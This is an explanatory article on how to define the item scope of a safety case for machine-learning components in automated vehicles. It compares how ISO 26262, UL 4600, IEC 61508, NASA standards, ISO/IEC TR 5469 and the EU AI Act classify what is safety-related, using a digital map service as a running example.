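# Defining the item scope of a safety case: which functions, components and properties of a machine-learning system are safety-related

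## What is the "item" of a safety case, and how far does it extend beyond the vehicle?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Regulators in almost all highly complex industries now use safety cases, according to ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance that the UK Ministry of Defence publishes for its own projects. Developers of self-driving vehicles also use them. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) looks at UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, and traces its definition of a safety case to the British defence standard Def Stan 00-56.

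A safety case covers only what its authors include in the *item*, the whole system that the case is about. The *item scope* states what belongs to the item and which of its aspects are safety-related, meaning that they can raise or lower the risk of harm by working, failing or performing poorly. The item is harder to define for a driverless taxi than for a toaster, because the car depends on maps that another company may compile, a neural network that engineers trained in a data centre, a mobile phone network, and a depot where technicians clean the sensors. Whether these belong to the item depends partly on which standard the authors follow, because UL 4600 defines the word more broadly than ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles.

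### Claims, hazards and risk

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of the safety firm Edge Case Research, presented these to mining-safety specialists as three questions: what does "safe" mean, why do we think it's safe, and where's the data? Suppose the claim is that a robotaxi stops in time for pedestrians who step off the kerb. The argument breaks this into steps. The cameras must capture the person, the software must recognise a person, the planner must choose to brake, and the brakes must work. Each step needs evidence, such as detection rates by day and by night, track tests, and failure rates for the brake hardware. ASEMS accepts factual, historical, analytical, test and even judgmental evidence. The guidance also calls for evidence that the safety requirements are valid and match the system as designed and implemented, which is hard to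 supply for a part that nobody listed.

The argument concerns hazards and risks, which the standards define differently, as Koopman and Widen show in their comparison. In ISO 26262, harm is physical injury or damage to people, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which the standard defines as behaviour of an *item* that departs from its design intent. The boundary of the item therefore has to be set before its hazards can be listed. If a map server lies outside the item, then on a strict reading a wrong speed limit from that server is not a malfunction of the item.

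ISO 21448, a companion standard, covers vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken. Its central term is the functional insufficiency, a gap in specification or performance that can cause hazardous behaviour. For example, a camera system may work exactly as built and still overlook a pedestrian in a dark coat under weak street lighting. UL 4600 widens the range of consequences to *losses*, which include harm to people, injury to animals, and damage to property or the environment.

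In this field, the "given environment" in the definition of a safety case is called the operational design domain, or ODD. It is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the system is designed to operate. A robotaxi's ODD might be the paved streets of one city, in dry weather or light rain, at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

### From sensor to brake

The car records its surroundings with cameras, radar and often lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Planning software predicts where the objects will go and picks a path. A controller converts the path into steering and braking commands, which actuators (motors and valves) carry out.

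At least one link in this chain usually contains an ML component, that is, a trained model together with the software and hardware that run it. In perception, a typical use, engineers train a model on many labelled images instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. The model's behaviour on the road then depends on which images people collected and how they labelled them, perhaps years before the car was built. The vehicle is an awkward boundary for the item mainly because much of what determines an ML component's behaviour lies outside the car.

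An item scope has to cover functions, components and properties, and it helps to distinguish them. A *function* is something the vehicle does, such as braking for a pedestrian. A *component* is a part that helps perform a function, such as the pedestrian detector behind the front camera. A *property* is a measurable quality, such as the time between the pedestrian's first step into the road and the brakes engaging. The three do not correspond one to one. The same detector serves both braking and steering around a cyclist, and the reaction time depends on the whole chain, so a list of components alone would miss it.

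### The item in ISO 26262

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers safety-related systems that include electrical or electronic parts and are installed in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. The first edition covered only passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms. The standard addresses hazards that these systems can cause by malfunctioning, including hazards from their interaction. It covers fire, smoke, electric shock and similar hazards only when such a malfunction directly causes them.

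In that field, an item is a system, or a combination of systems, that implements a function or part of a function at the vehicle level. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) quotes this definition and adds that the standard treats a vehicle function as behaviour that the customer can observe and that one or more items implement. In automatic emergency braking, for example, the driver observes the car braking, and a radar, a computer and the brakes together implement that behaviour.

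*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) also distinguishes the item, which is the functional, non-technical view, from the *system*, which is its physical realisation in hardware and software. The hardware and software behind an item must include at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator. A pedestrian detector on its own therefore cannot be an item, however much depends on it. The safety work covers it only if it is an element of an item that includes an actuator. The 2018 paper takes the whole automated vehicle as its item and acknowledges that the number of requirements then explodes and "may even become infinite", because the vehicle has to cope with so many tasks and conditions.

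The ISO 26262 process starts with the *item definition*, which describes the item, its functionality, and its dependencies on and interactions with the driver, the environment and other items. *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025) lists among the bases for this definition the item's assumed behaviour at vehicle level, the operational scenarios that concern its functionality, its boundary and interfaces, and assumptions about its interaction with other items and elements. An outside data supplier would normally appear under the last of these. A proper item definition can include a map feed as an interface with an assumption attached, such as that the speed limits are current. Somebody still has to ensure that the assumption is true, but the item definition by itself does not assign that responsibility.

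The 5G Automotive Association (5GAA), an industry group of telecom and car companies, tested how far an item can extend beyond a single vehicle. Its *Safety Treatment in Connected and Autonomous Driving Functions Report* (2019) starts from the view that ISO 26262 assumes a functional safety approach limited to one vehicle, without communication between vehicles or with infrastructure. The working group still followed the ISO 26262 steps (item definition, hazard and risk analysis, safety goals) for two cases that break this assumption. The first was tele-operated driving, in which a control centre steers or directs a vehicle over a telecom network. The second was a warning that a braking vehicle sends to the vehicles behind it, so the item includes more than one vehicle. The steps yielded safety goals and possible requirements, but the working group left the industry to agree on how to split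 safety requirements between the sending and receiving vehicles, and on which integrity level (ISO 26262's grade of required rigour) both should use.

Koopman and Widen interpret the ISO item broadly, as an autonomous vehicle together with its runtime support infrastructure, and they note that the standard allows other interpretations. Even their interpretation excludes the training set, the labelling instructions and the simulator used for testing, because developers use these before the vehicle sets off and not at runtime.

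### The item in UL 4600

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit American standards organisation, issued the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020. The standard sets out criteria for judging whether a safety case is well formed and reasonably complete. It prescribes no design process, and UL's *Intent and key principles* says the standard sets no pass or fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, each clause is a requirement followed by a set of "prompt elements", which are topics to consider when writing a safety case.

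UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) defines the item as "a vehicle plus all other support contributing to safety". The current edition (UL, 2023) uses "item" rather than "system" or "product" because safety might rely on infrastructure, services, support processes and other factors that people might not normally consider part of a system such as a vehicle. These factors belong to the item where they "materially affect its safety", so it does not matter who owns them or where they are located. When Fratrik and Nneji presented the standard, their examples of infrastructure that a safety case should consider ranged from the vehicle itself to roads, data networks and cloud computing.

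The item can also be larger than one vehicle. For a platoon, a group of vehicles that drive together as a team, UL allows either each vehicle or the whole platoon to be treated as an item. If the platoon is the item, its design must not make any single vehicle less safe.

| | ISO 26262 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| What the item is | The system or systems that implement a vehicle-level function | The vehicle plus the infrastructure, services and support that materially affect its safety |
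| A typical item | Automatic emergency braking | A robotaxi with its maps, route server and maintenance |
| What counts as harm | Injury to people | Injury to people or animals, damage to property or the environment |
| Where the danger comes from | Malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems | Anything in the item that adds risk, including data, tools and human acts |
| How engineers judge the risk | In practice, hazard by hazard | Over the item as a whole |

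The last row shows why the wider boundary matters in practice. Koopman and Widen describe industry practice under ISO 26262 as identifying hazards, reducing the risk from each to a reasonable level and then deeming the system safe. UL 4600 requires acceptable risk for the item overall, and highly recommends adding up the item's total risk. If a service is left out of the item, its risk is missing from the total, which is then too low without any visible gap.

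A project can use both meanings of "item" at once, and many will. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the text, describes UL 4600 as an umbrella framework under which most teams are expected to use ISO 26262 or the American military standard MIL-STD-882. A UL item will then contain several ISO items, such as the braking system and the steering. Problems are most likely where the UL item includes something that no ISO item covers. For example, a route-planning server is not installed in the car, so the team that writes the ISO item definitions may draw its boundary at the antenna, but the UL safety case still has to account for the server. For nested cases, ASEMS recommends reconciling the safety cases of sub-systems with that of the whole, and checking that somebody has dealt with the interfaces and the assumptions.

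### What UL puts inside

The published scope of UL 4600 includes off-board functions that take part in controlling the vehicle, such as a cloud-based route planning system. This inclusion appears as a note in the list of exclusions, directly under the exclusion of modes whose control lies outside the item. Without the note, a reader might conclude that anything in the cloud is also excluded.

The scope has two entries for data. The first covers wrong, incomplete or misleading data from sensors while the vehicle operates. The second covers flawed or biased data from earlier or elsewhere: test data, field reports, other validation data, and the training data of machine-learning models. For an ML component, the second entry is probably the most important in the scope. If the people who labelled the training images marked cyclists carelessly, the car may misjudge cyclists years later even if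 every part works, and a safety case whose item began at the camera lens would have no place to record the cause.

Simulation models are also in scope, because an imprecise model can make a poor vehicle look good in testing. The scope also includes defects in supporting systems, which UL lists as data collection, data processing, communications, engineering support systems, tools and infrastructure support. The lifecycle entry covers the collection of design data, implementation, testing, operations, maintenance, updates and retirement, as well as changes in the outside world, such as new types of object on the road. Occupants, pedestrians, cargo handlers, maintainers and inspectors are included both as sources of risk and as safeguards against it, through what they do and what they fail to do.

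UL also covers disorderly environments. One of its examples is a farm field used as an overflow car park, with no lane markings or positioning beacons, and with cows and hay bales scattered about. Another is a crowd at a fire, with hoses across the street and injured people calling for a ride to hospital. A developer whose vehicle needs lane markings must explicitly disclaim unstructured places in the safety case. The vehicle does not have to provide full service in the farm field, but the developer has to consider the situation and argue that the risk is acceptable despite it.

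### What UL leaves out

The largest exclusion is the effectiveness of human supervision. UL 4600 assumes that the item drives itself from a defined starting state to a defined end state without human help, so a safety case under it takes no credit for an alert safety driver or a skilled remote operator. Two worked examples of handoffs, in which the vehicle passes control to a person, show where the item's scope ends.

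In one example, the vehicle is not designed to hand control to an occupant during a trip, but it tries to do so with three seconds' warning. The attempt is in scope because the vehicle has left its fully autonomous mode. Whether three seconds is enough warning and whether the occupant is a qualified driver are out of scope. In the other example, the design allows a handoff with ten seconds' warning. The safety case must address a vehicle that gives less than ten seconds' warning, and a faulty brake control that keeps the human from regaining control at the appointed time. It need not address whether ten seconds is long enough in a given situation, whether the driver is sitting in the right position or is fit to drive, or how safe the car is once the human has control.

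UL 4600 covers what the machine does but not what the person can do. A car could give drivers ten seconds' notice before every handoff, meet all of the standard's handoff requirements, and still be dangerous because drivers need fifteen. This gap doesn't matter for a vehicle with no driver, but the developer of a car that drives itself on the motorway and hands over at the exit needs a second argument from another source. For remote driving, the safety case similarly covers the vehicle's response to remote commands and the proper transmission of data to the operator, but not whether remote driving is safe overall. The 5GAA working group instead included both ends of the link in its tele-operation item from the start. UL 4600 treats human work other than driving in a similar way. The safety case must identify that it relies on a technician's inspection, but the psychology of keeping technicians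 careful is outside the standard.

General vehicle safety, such as crash protection, seat belts and refuelling, is also excluded, as are the design of safe batteries and mechanical matters such as sharp edges. Legal and ethical questions, including how much risk society should accept, are outside the scope. Information security is excluded except for a general requirement for a security plan and some prompts specific to autonomous vehicles, but physical attacks, such as someone smashing a sensor, are in scope.

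These are limits of the standard, and it would be a mistake to copy them into the item scope of a particular vehicle. Under UL, authors should refer to such topics wherever they are relevant to the safety case, although the standard doesn't supply the technical detail. A battery fire in a robotaxi can still kill a passenger, so the argument has to address it, most likely by pointing to conformity with another standard. By contrast, UL lists ride quality and fuel economy as examples of quality that is *not* safety-related, but whether that is true depends on the case. Jerky braking is a matter of comfort for someone in a seat belt, but it can break a standing passenger's hip in a driverless bus, which makes ride quality safety-related there.

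### Conditions outside the operational design domain

Developers can make a safety case easier by shrinking the ODD, for example by excluding snow if the vehicle copes badly with it. UL permits this and in many cases expects it, but requires whoever excludes something to argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk.

In the snow example, the developer has excluded snow, but the safety case still covers it because some snow will fall without being forecast while vehicles are on the road. The developer argues that the vehicle can end its trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow, and that snow is so rare in the place of deployment that the extra risk from occasional stops in a traffic lane is acceptable. The developer has to provide evidence for the second claim. The argument holds only for that place, so if the company opens a service in a colder city, it needs a new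 argument even with the same software and ODD.

In the other example, the developer excludes unpaved roads without lane markings. The safety case argues that map creation and geofencing, a software boundary the vehicle may not cross, will keep the vehicle off all these roads. It must also argue that the company quickly spots roads being repaved, which carry traffic for a while without markings.

As both examples show, taking a condition out of the ODD tends to bring components into the item. If the developer excludes unpaved roads, safety depends on the map, the geofence and whatever process informs the company of road works. If the developer excludes snow, safety depends on a means of detecting snow and probably on a weather forecast before departure. Most of these only supply data, and some belong to other firms.

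Koopman and Widen explain why staying within operating limits depends more on the machine itself in an autonomous vehicle than in older machines. Definitions of safety have long been limited to stated conditions, but a human, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather, often kept the machine within them. Without that human, another actor must enforce the limits, and by default this is the autonomous system. It may have to refuse a trip, and it needs an acceptably safe response when conditions push it out of its ODD at short notice. Enforcing the ODD therefore belongs within the scope of safety.

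Stopping can also cause harm. Robotaxis in San Francisco that halted to avoid a crash have obstructed emergency responders, and the snow argument would have to account for such harm when it accepts "occasional" stops. Defence guidance also recognises that restrictions can do harm. ASEMS tells projects that accept a system with limitations on its use to ask how they will enforce the limitations, whether these introduce additional hazards, and whether several of them might interact in a way that degrades safety. The question about interaction is a useful addition because UL's two examples consider each exclusion separately. For example, heavy snow can cover the lane markings on a paved road, and a geofence will not detect that the road has become unmarked.

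### Clause 5.7 and the lifecycle

The scope statement defines what UL 4600 covers. Clause 5.7 applies to the individual safety case and requires its argument to identify the safety-related aspects of the item across the item's lifecycle. The argument therefore has to name those aspects for every phase in which they can affect risk. A general statement that "the vehicle and its support" are in scope is unlikely to satisfy the clause.

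For the pedestrian detector, very little of such a list would appear on a diagram of the car. The list might begin with the choice of training images and the rules for labelling them. It might then cover aligning the camera on the assembly line and, once the car is in service, cleaning the lens, replacing a cracked windscreen with one of slightly different glass, and reporting to the developer what the detector misses. Each new version of the model raises the questions about training data again, and it may also disrupt a planner that engineers tuned to the old version's behaviour.

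Citations of the clause should name the edition. The voting draft that UL (2019) released for personal use is nearly identical to the first edition of 2020. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements in Section 5, which covers the safety case and contains the clause. Philip Koopman, who wrote the original proposal for the standard and *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022), described that edition's changes to top-level requirements as minor and much of the rest as clarification. The third edition, dated 17 March 2023, added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The American National Standards Institute's catalogue still lists the third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent, although Koopman had expected a new version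 every year or two in his unofficial guide. According to the guide, a team that built its safety case on an older edition may keep using that edition for a reasonable transition period and still claim conformance.

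## What makes a function or component safety-related?

Clause 5.7 of UL 4600 requires safety case authors to name the safety-related aspects of the item, but they still need a way to identify them. Road-vehicle standards, general industrial standards, NASA and European law all offer tests, which can classify the same component differently.

A map service illustrates the differences well because it sends no control commands to a car. Suppose a mapping company photographs every road from survey cars, uses an ML model to read lane lines and speed-limit signs from the images, and delivers the map to its customers' cars each night. The map gives a limit of 80 kilometres an hour for a motorway exit with a tight bend, but the posted limit is 50. A car that follows the map enters the bend too fast and hits the barrier. One customer sells a car that keeps its speed and lane while a driver watches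 the road, and another runs driverless taxis.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Under ISO 26262, engineers take a way in which a vehicle function can malfunction, combine it with a driving situation, and rate the resulting event on three scales. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a paper by four Qualcomm engineers, set out the classes:

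- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light to moderate injuries) and S2 (severe or life-threatening injuries that people will probably survive) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain).
- Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability). It measures how often the vehicle is in the situation, such as on a motorway exit, and not how often a component fails.
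- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) through C1 (simply controllable) and C2 (normally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

Together, the ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which ranges from A to D, with D the most demanding. Events with too little risk for an ASIL are classed as QM ("quality management"), meaning that ordinary quality processes suffice.

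| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

A shortcut is to add the three digits. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives QM. This matches all 36 cells in the table but fails for the zero classes. For example, S3, E4 and C0 add up to 7, which would give A, but an event that people can generally control (C0) needs no ASIL.

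Abbaspour and colleagues list some typical ASIL ratings. Unintended airbag deployment and certain self-steering failures are ASIL D, and some kinds of unintended braking or acceleration are ASIL C. Failures of brake lights or of front and rear-view cameras are ASIL B, and the loss of the rear lights on both sides is ASIL A.

An analyst might rate the wrong speed limit at the motorway exit S2, because belted occupants who hit a barrier will probably survive, and E3, because cars take such exits fairly often. In the car with a driver, seeing the bend and braking is easy enough for C1, so the sum is 6 and the result is QM. Nobody in the driverless taxi can brake, so controllability becomes C3, the sum rises to 8, and the result is ASIL B, even though the map, the error and the bend are the same.

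Removing the driver has this effect across the table. In the C1 column, 9 of the 12 combinations are QM, compared with 3 in the C3 column. Abbaspour and colleagues also expect some systems to move to higher ASILs as drivers become less able to help. A hazard in a driverless vehicle is not always C3, since a cyclist may be able to swerve out of the way, but a manufacturer that claims a lower class is relying on somebody outside the vehicle to avoid the harm.

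Engineers assign an ASIL to a hazardous event and to the safety goal meant to prevent it, which here might be "do not enter a bend too fast". They then pass the rating down to the elements that achieve the goal. The map service gets a rating only if they trace the goal as far as the map, which they will not do if the item ends at the car's antenna.

### Hazards without a fault

The road authority may have lowered the speed limit last week. In that case, the survey images were accurate, the model read the old sign correctly and the server delivered the map on time, but the map is still wrong. No part of the system has malfunctioned, so a method that starts from malfunctions may miss the event.

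ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, covers such cases. It also covers foreseeable misuse, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). As Abbaspour and colleagues apply the standard's initial screen, an event needs a residual-risk assessment if its severity and controllability classes are both above zero. Unlike the ASIL table, this screen does not use exposure. With a driver on board, the wrong limit is S2 and C1, so it is rated QM under ISO 26262 but still needs an assessment under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues get the same two results for a hands-off driving feature.

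The paper states the condition inconsistently, using "or" in two places and "and" in its worked example. "And" is the sensible version, because with "or" an event that injures nobody would need an assessment merely because nobody could prevent it. The paper also suggests that no ASIL hazard exists if either severity or controllability is 1 or lower, but its own table gives ASIL B for S3, E4 and C1. QM is certain regardless of exposure only if both severity and controllability are at most 1.

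After the screen, engineers consider frequency again. They compare the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion, such as that the automated function must be no riskier than a competent human driver, and derive measurable targets for each class of scenario. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of one undesired event per million kilometres. For the map service, somebody would have to estimate how often the map is out of date at places where that matters, and what the car does when it is.

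The resulting measures may be modest. In the paper's worked example, a module that checks whether the car is inside its permitted area must synchronise its map with a central server at least once every 24 hours. If the update fails, the car may not drive fully autonomously until it receives a new update or an offline dataset with at least 95 per cent overlap confirms the boundary. This rule protects against a failed download, but not against outdated data on the server, such as a sign that has changed since the mapping company last photographed it.

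ISO/PAS 8800 supplements both road-vehicle standards to cover AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems*, an overview by the testing and certification company UL Solutions, the document addresses AI elements in the vehicle and their interactions with AI elements elsewhere that can affect vehicle safety directly or indirectly. The mapping company's sign-reading model fits that description even though it never runs in a car.

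### Safety functions in IEC 61508

ISO 26262 adapts an older standard, IEC 61508, to road vehicles. IEC 61508 applies to electrical, electronic and programmable systems in many industries. The National Academies describe it as the source of basic requirements that other standards expand for particular domains, such as railways.

The standard starts from a machine or plant and the protection it needs. In its 2010 edition, a *safety function* is intended to achieve or maintain a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. A *safety-related system* is a designated system that carries out the required safety functions. Engineers express the required rigour as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights could require SIL 1 and fly-by-wire flight controls would need SIL 4.

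In a chemical reactor, for example, one system regulates the temperature to maintain product quality, and another shuts the reactor down if the pressure gets too high. The shutdown is the safety function. The pressure sensor is part of the safety-related system, even though it issues no commands, because the shutdown cannot work without it.

By the same reasoning, the map service belongs to a safety-related system if a designated safety function needs it. For example, the taxi might have a speed limiter that overrides the planning software before sharp bends and takes its limits from the map. The limiter would be a safety function and the map one of its inputs. The definitions are harder to apply if the taxi has no separate limiter and the planner looks up a speed in the map, because slowing for the bend is then part of ordinary driving but also keeps the passengers from hitting the barrier.

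A third edition of IEC 61508 is in preparation to replace the 2010 edition. The committee draft of its definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), went to national committees in February 2025 for a vote that closed in May. It adds definitions on AI as a class of software technology, off-line support tools, diagnostic functions and levels of independence. The definitions on off-line tools could matter to a mapping company, whose software finishes running before any car sets off. A catalogue entry for the European version gives 7 September 2026 as the publication date but lists the status as "Not Published". The draft carries a warning against using it for reference, so a safety case should cite the 2010 edition until the final text is out.

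### NASA's criteria for safety-critical software

NASA classifies pieces of software, whereas ISO 26262 rates events. Under NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022), software is safety-critical if it meets at least one of five criteria:

- It causes or contributes to a hazardous condition or event.
- It provides control or mitigation for such a condition or event.
- It controls safety-critical functions.
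- It mitigates damage if a hazardous condition or event occurs.
- It detects and reports a potentially hazardous state and takes corrective action.

A note ties the classification to the hazard analysis, to which engineers must be able to trace it.

None of the five criteria names software that only processes data. An older NASA checklist, the "litmus test", included software that "processes data or analyzes trends that lead directly to safety decisions", such as when to cut the power to a wind tunnel. It also covered software that detects, reports "and/or" takes corrective action, whereas the 2022 text has only "and". Read literally, the 2022 criterion no longer covers a program that only detects a danger and tells an operator.

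Data processing now appears among the questions that guide the hazard analysis, which are listed in an appendix to the standard and in NASA's *SWE-205*, a handbook page on identifying safety-critical software. Analysts have to consider whether the software processes or displays data for safety-critical decisions, whether its analysis affects hazardous operations, and whether it provides safety-critical cautions and warnings. If the answer to any of these is yes, the software will usually meet the first criterion, since software that feeds wrong data into a safety-critical decision contributes to a hazardous condition. But the analyst has to make that connection, whereas under the litmus test, processing such data was enough by itself to make the software safety-critical.

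The map service meets the first criterion once the hazard analysis links the wrong limit to the crash. The handbook's list of possible causes includes stale data and input values that are "in range but incorrect", and a limit of 80 in place of 50 fits the second description. NASA's assurance staff must also confirm that the project has tested the values of safety-critical loaded and uplinked data that affect hazardous behaviour. A nightly map delivery is a close equivalent of such data.

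Other consequences suit ML components less well. The staff must confirm that tests cover all of the safety-critical code, or obtain a risk assessment that explains why full coverage is not possible. But covering all the code that runs a neural network reveals little about what the network has learned from its training images.

The criteria above come from revision B of the standard. NASA's handbook lists that revision under "Old versions", so a team should check for a newer revision before citing it.

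### AI inside a safety function and AI beside it

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, classifies AI by how it relates to a safety function. According to UL Solutions, the report covers AI inside a safety-related function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety-related functions.

The report expresses the position as a *usage level*:

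- Level A is for AI within the safety-related system. It is A1 if the AI can make the system's decisions automatically and A2 if it cannot, for example because it only runs diagnostics.
- Level B is for AI that engineers use to develop the system, with the same division into B1 and B2.
- Level C is for AI that is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly.
- Level D is for AI that cannot affect a safety function, because the design segregates it sufficiently and controls its behaviour.

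The mapping company's model could fall under level A, B or C. If the speed limiter relies on the map while the taxi is driving, there is a good case for level A. A team that treats the map as part of the vehicle's design might see the model as a development tool and choose B. If the taxi uses the map only to pick a route, C fits best, because a route with more tight bends makes the limiter intervene more often. The level therefore depends on how the customer uses the map, which the mapping company may not know.

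Level C is the most useful of these for data suppliers. If the only categories were "safety function" and "everything else", the route planner would fall into the second and receive no further analysis. The successor document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, so it can set requirements, unlike a technical report, which can only inform.

### The "safety component" in the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, legal duties depend on how an AI system is classified. A system is "high-risk" if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by certain EU product laws and must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The Act also treats the uses listed in its Annex III as high-risk.

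The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component when it came into force on 27 July 2026. A component of a product or AI system still qualifies if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people's health and safety or property. It also qualifies if it "fulfils a safety function", but the amendment adds that its intended purpose must be to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property.

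Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the new wording as a narrower, safety-focused test. Under a recital in the regulation, systems intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience do not fulfil a safety function. A route optimiser therefore has no safety function, but it can still meet the definition if its failure endangers somebody. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, by ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, separates route optimisation from safety-critical controls and concludes that systems used only for convenience, optimisation or general assistance are no longer high-risk, which is broader than the definition supports. Other provisions also affect the scope. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists a new Article 6(1a) among the changes that narrow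 it from 2 August 2028.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) is the most detailed official guidance, though it predates the amendment. Its explanation of a safety function is close to the wording legislators later adopted. The provider determines the system's purpose through its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. It has less control over whether the system qualifies because of the effects of its failure, since that depends on how the system behaves in the product.

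The draft uses "failure" broadly, to include false positives and false negatives, drifting performance, late outputs, misclassifications that lead to hazardous control decisions, and failures caused by outside influences such as an unforeseen input format. The danger must be more than theoretical. For example, an AI system that tunes the combustion of a household gas appliance to save energy has no safety function, but it is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. A system that only schedules the heating around the household's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result is a cold room or a higher bill. The draft also counts lane assistance as a safety component, even if the provider markets it as improving the user experience, because unexpected steering could cause a collision.

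These guidelines are a draft, and the consultation on them ran until 23 June 2026, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). They are also not binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states in the part on general principles that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The map service could qualify based on the effects of its failure, because the draft includes AI systems that providers supply remotely. However, the Act classifies AI systems, and a finished map is a file rather than an AI system. The AI system here is the sign-reading model, which runs at the mapping company and is arguably not a component of any car. This argument would be harder to make for a company that streams live corrections from its model than for one that sells a new map twice a year.

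Under the amended AI Act, the main requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products and their safety components. ERTICO gives vehicle safety components as an example for the August date. But EU vehicle-approval law is in Section B of the Act's Annex I, and only the classification rule and a few other articles apply directly to Section B products. Under the regulation, sector laws are expected to adopt equivalents of the Act's requirements on matters such as data governance and robustness "in due course". A carmaker therefore cannot determine its August 2028 duties from the AI Act alone.

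### Does the definition fit automated vehicles?

Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), a group led from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argue in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* that the usual idea of a safety component fits automated vehicles badly. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a safety component is something the product can function without, though less safely, such as an emergency stop or a detector for people near a machine. An automated vehicle has few parts like that. Without perception or planning it cannot drive at all, and a failure of either can kill someone. The group finds it intuitive to treat the AI in all the main layers of such a vehicle as safety components, and places digital maps in one of these layers, localisation.

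This objection to using the machinery definition for cars is sound, but it is weaker against the AI Act, whose definition does not require that the product be able to function without the component. The Commission's draft guidelines also state that the Act's definition is independent of those in sector laws. The Act's definition has the opposite problem, because a great many parts of a car can endanger someone if they fail. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that an average passenger car has more than 30,000 parts, and they ask for a clear statement of which AI systems count in which context. The July 2026 amendment clarifies purpose but does not list those systems.

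Warnings can also be safety-related, although the paper lists "vehicle warnings" with comfort functions and infotainment as things that a vehicle can do without and that are not safety-relevant. Brake lights warn the driver behind, and Abbaspour and colleagues rate their failure at ASIL B. When a car hands control back to a person, the warning makes the handover possible. If it fails, an analyst can no longer assume that the driver will brake, and the controllability rating may change from C1 to C3. NASA's questions include safety-critical cautions and warnings, and the Commission's draft lists the detection of situations that may lead to physical harm among preventive safety functions.

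Some warnings fit the paper's description, such as a reminder to change the cabin air filter. But the type of message is a poor guide to whether a warning fits. "Washer fluid low" is a minor nuisance in an ordinary car, but in a driverless taxi it may mean that the cameras will soon be too dirty to detect a pedestrian.

### Where the tests disagree

| Test | What it classifies | Map service, car with a driver | Map service, driverless taxi |
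|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazardous events, then the elements behind them | QM | ASIL B, if engineers trace the goal to the map |
| ISO 21448 | Hazardous scenarios, with or without a fault | Needs a risk assessment | Needs a risk assessment |
| IEC 61508 | Systems that carry out safety functions | In, if a safety function needs the map | In, if a safety function needs the map |
| NASA | Software | In, if the hazard analysis links it to a hazard | In, if the hazard analysis links it to a hazard |
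| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI, by its position relative to a safety function | Depends on how the car uses the map | Depends on how the taxi uses the map |
| EU AI Act | AI systems, by purpose or by failure | By failure, if the service counts as a component | By failure, if the service counts as a component |

A driver's presence changes the result only under ISO 26262, where a capable driver lowers the controllability class and therefore the ASIL. The ISO 21448 screen includes everything rated above C0, and the Commission's draft does not exempt lane assistance even when a driver is present. A team that moves a map service from a supervised car to a driverless one therefore has to redo its ASIL ratings, but a thorough analysis under the other tests would already have identified the map as safety-related.

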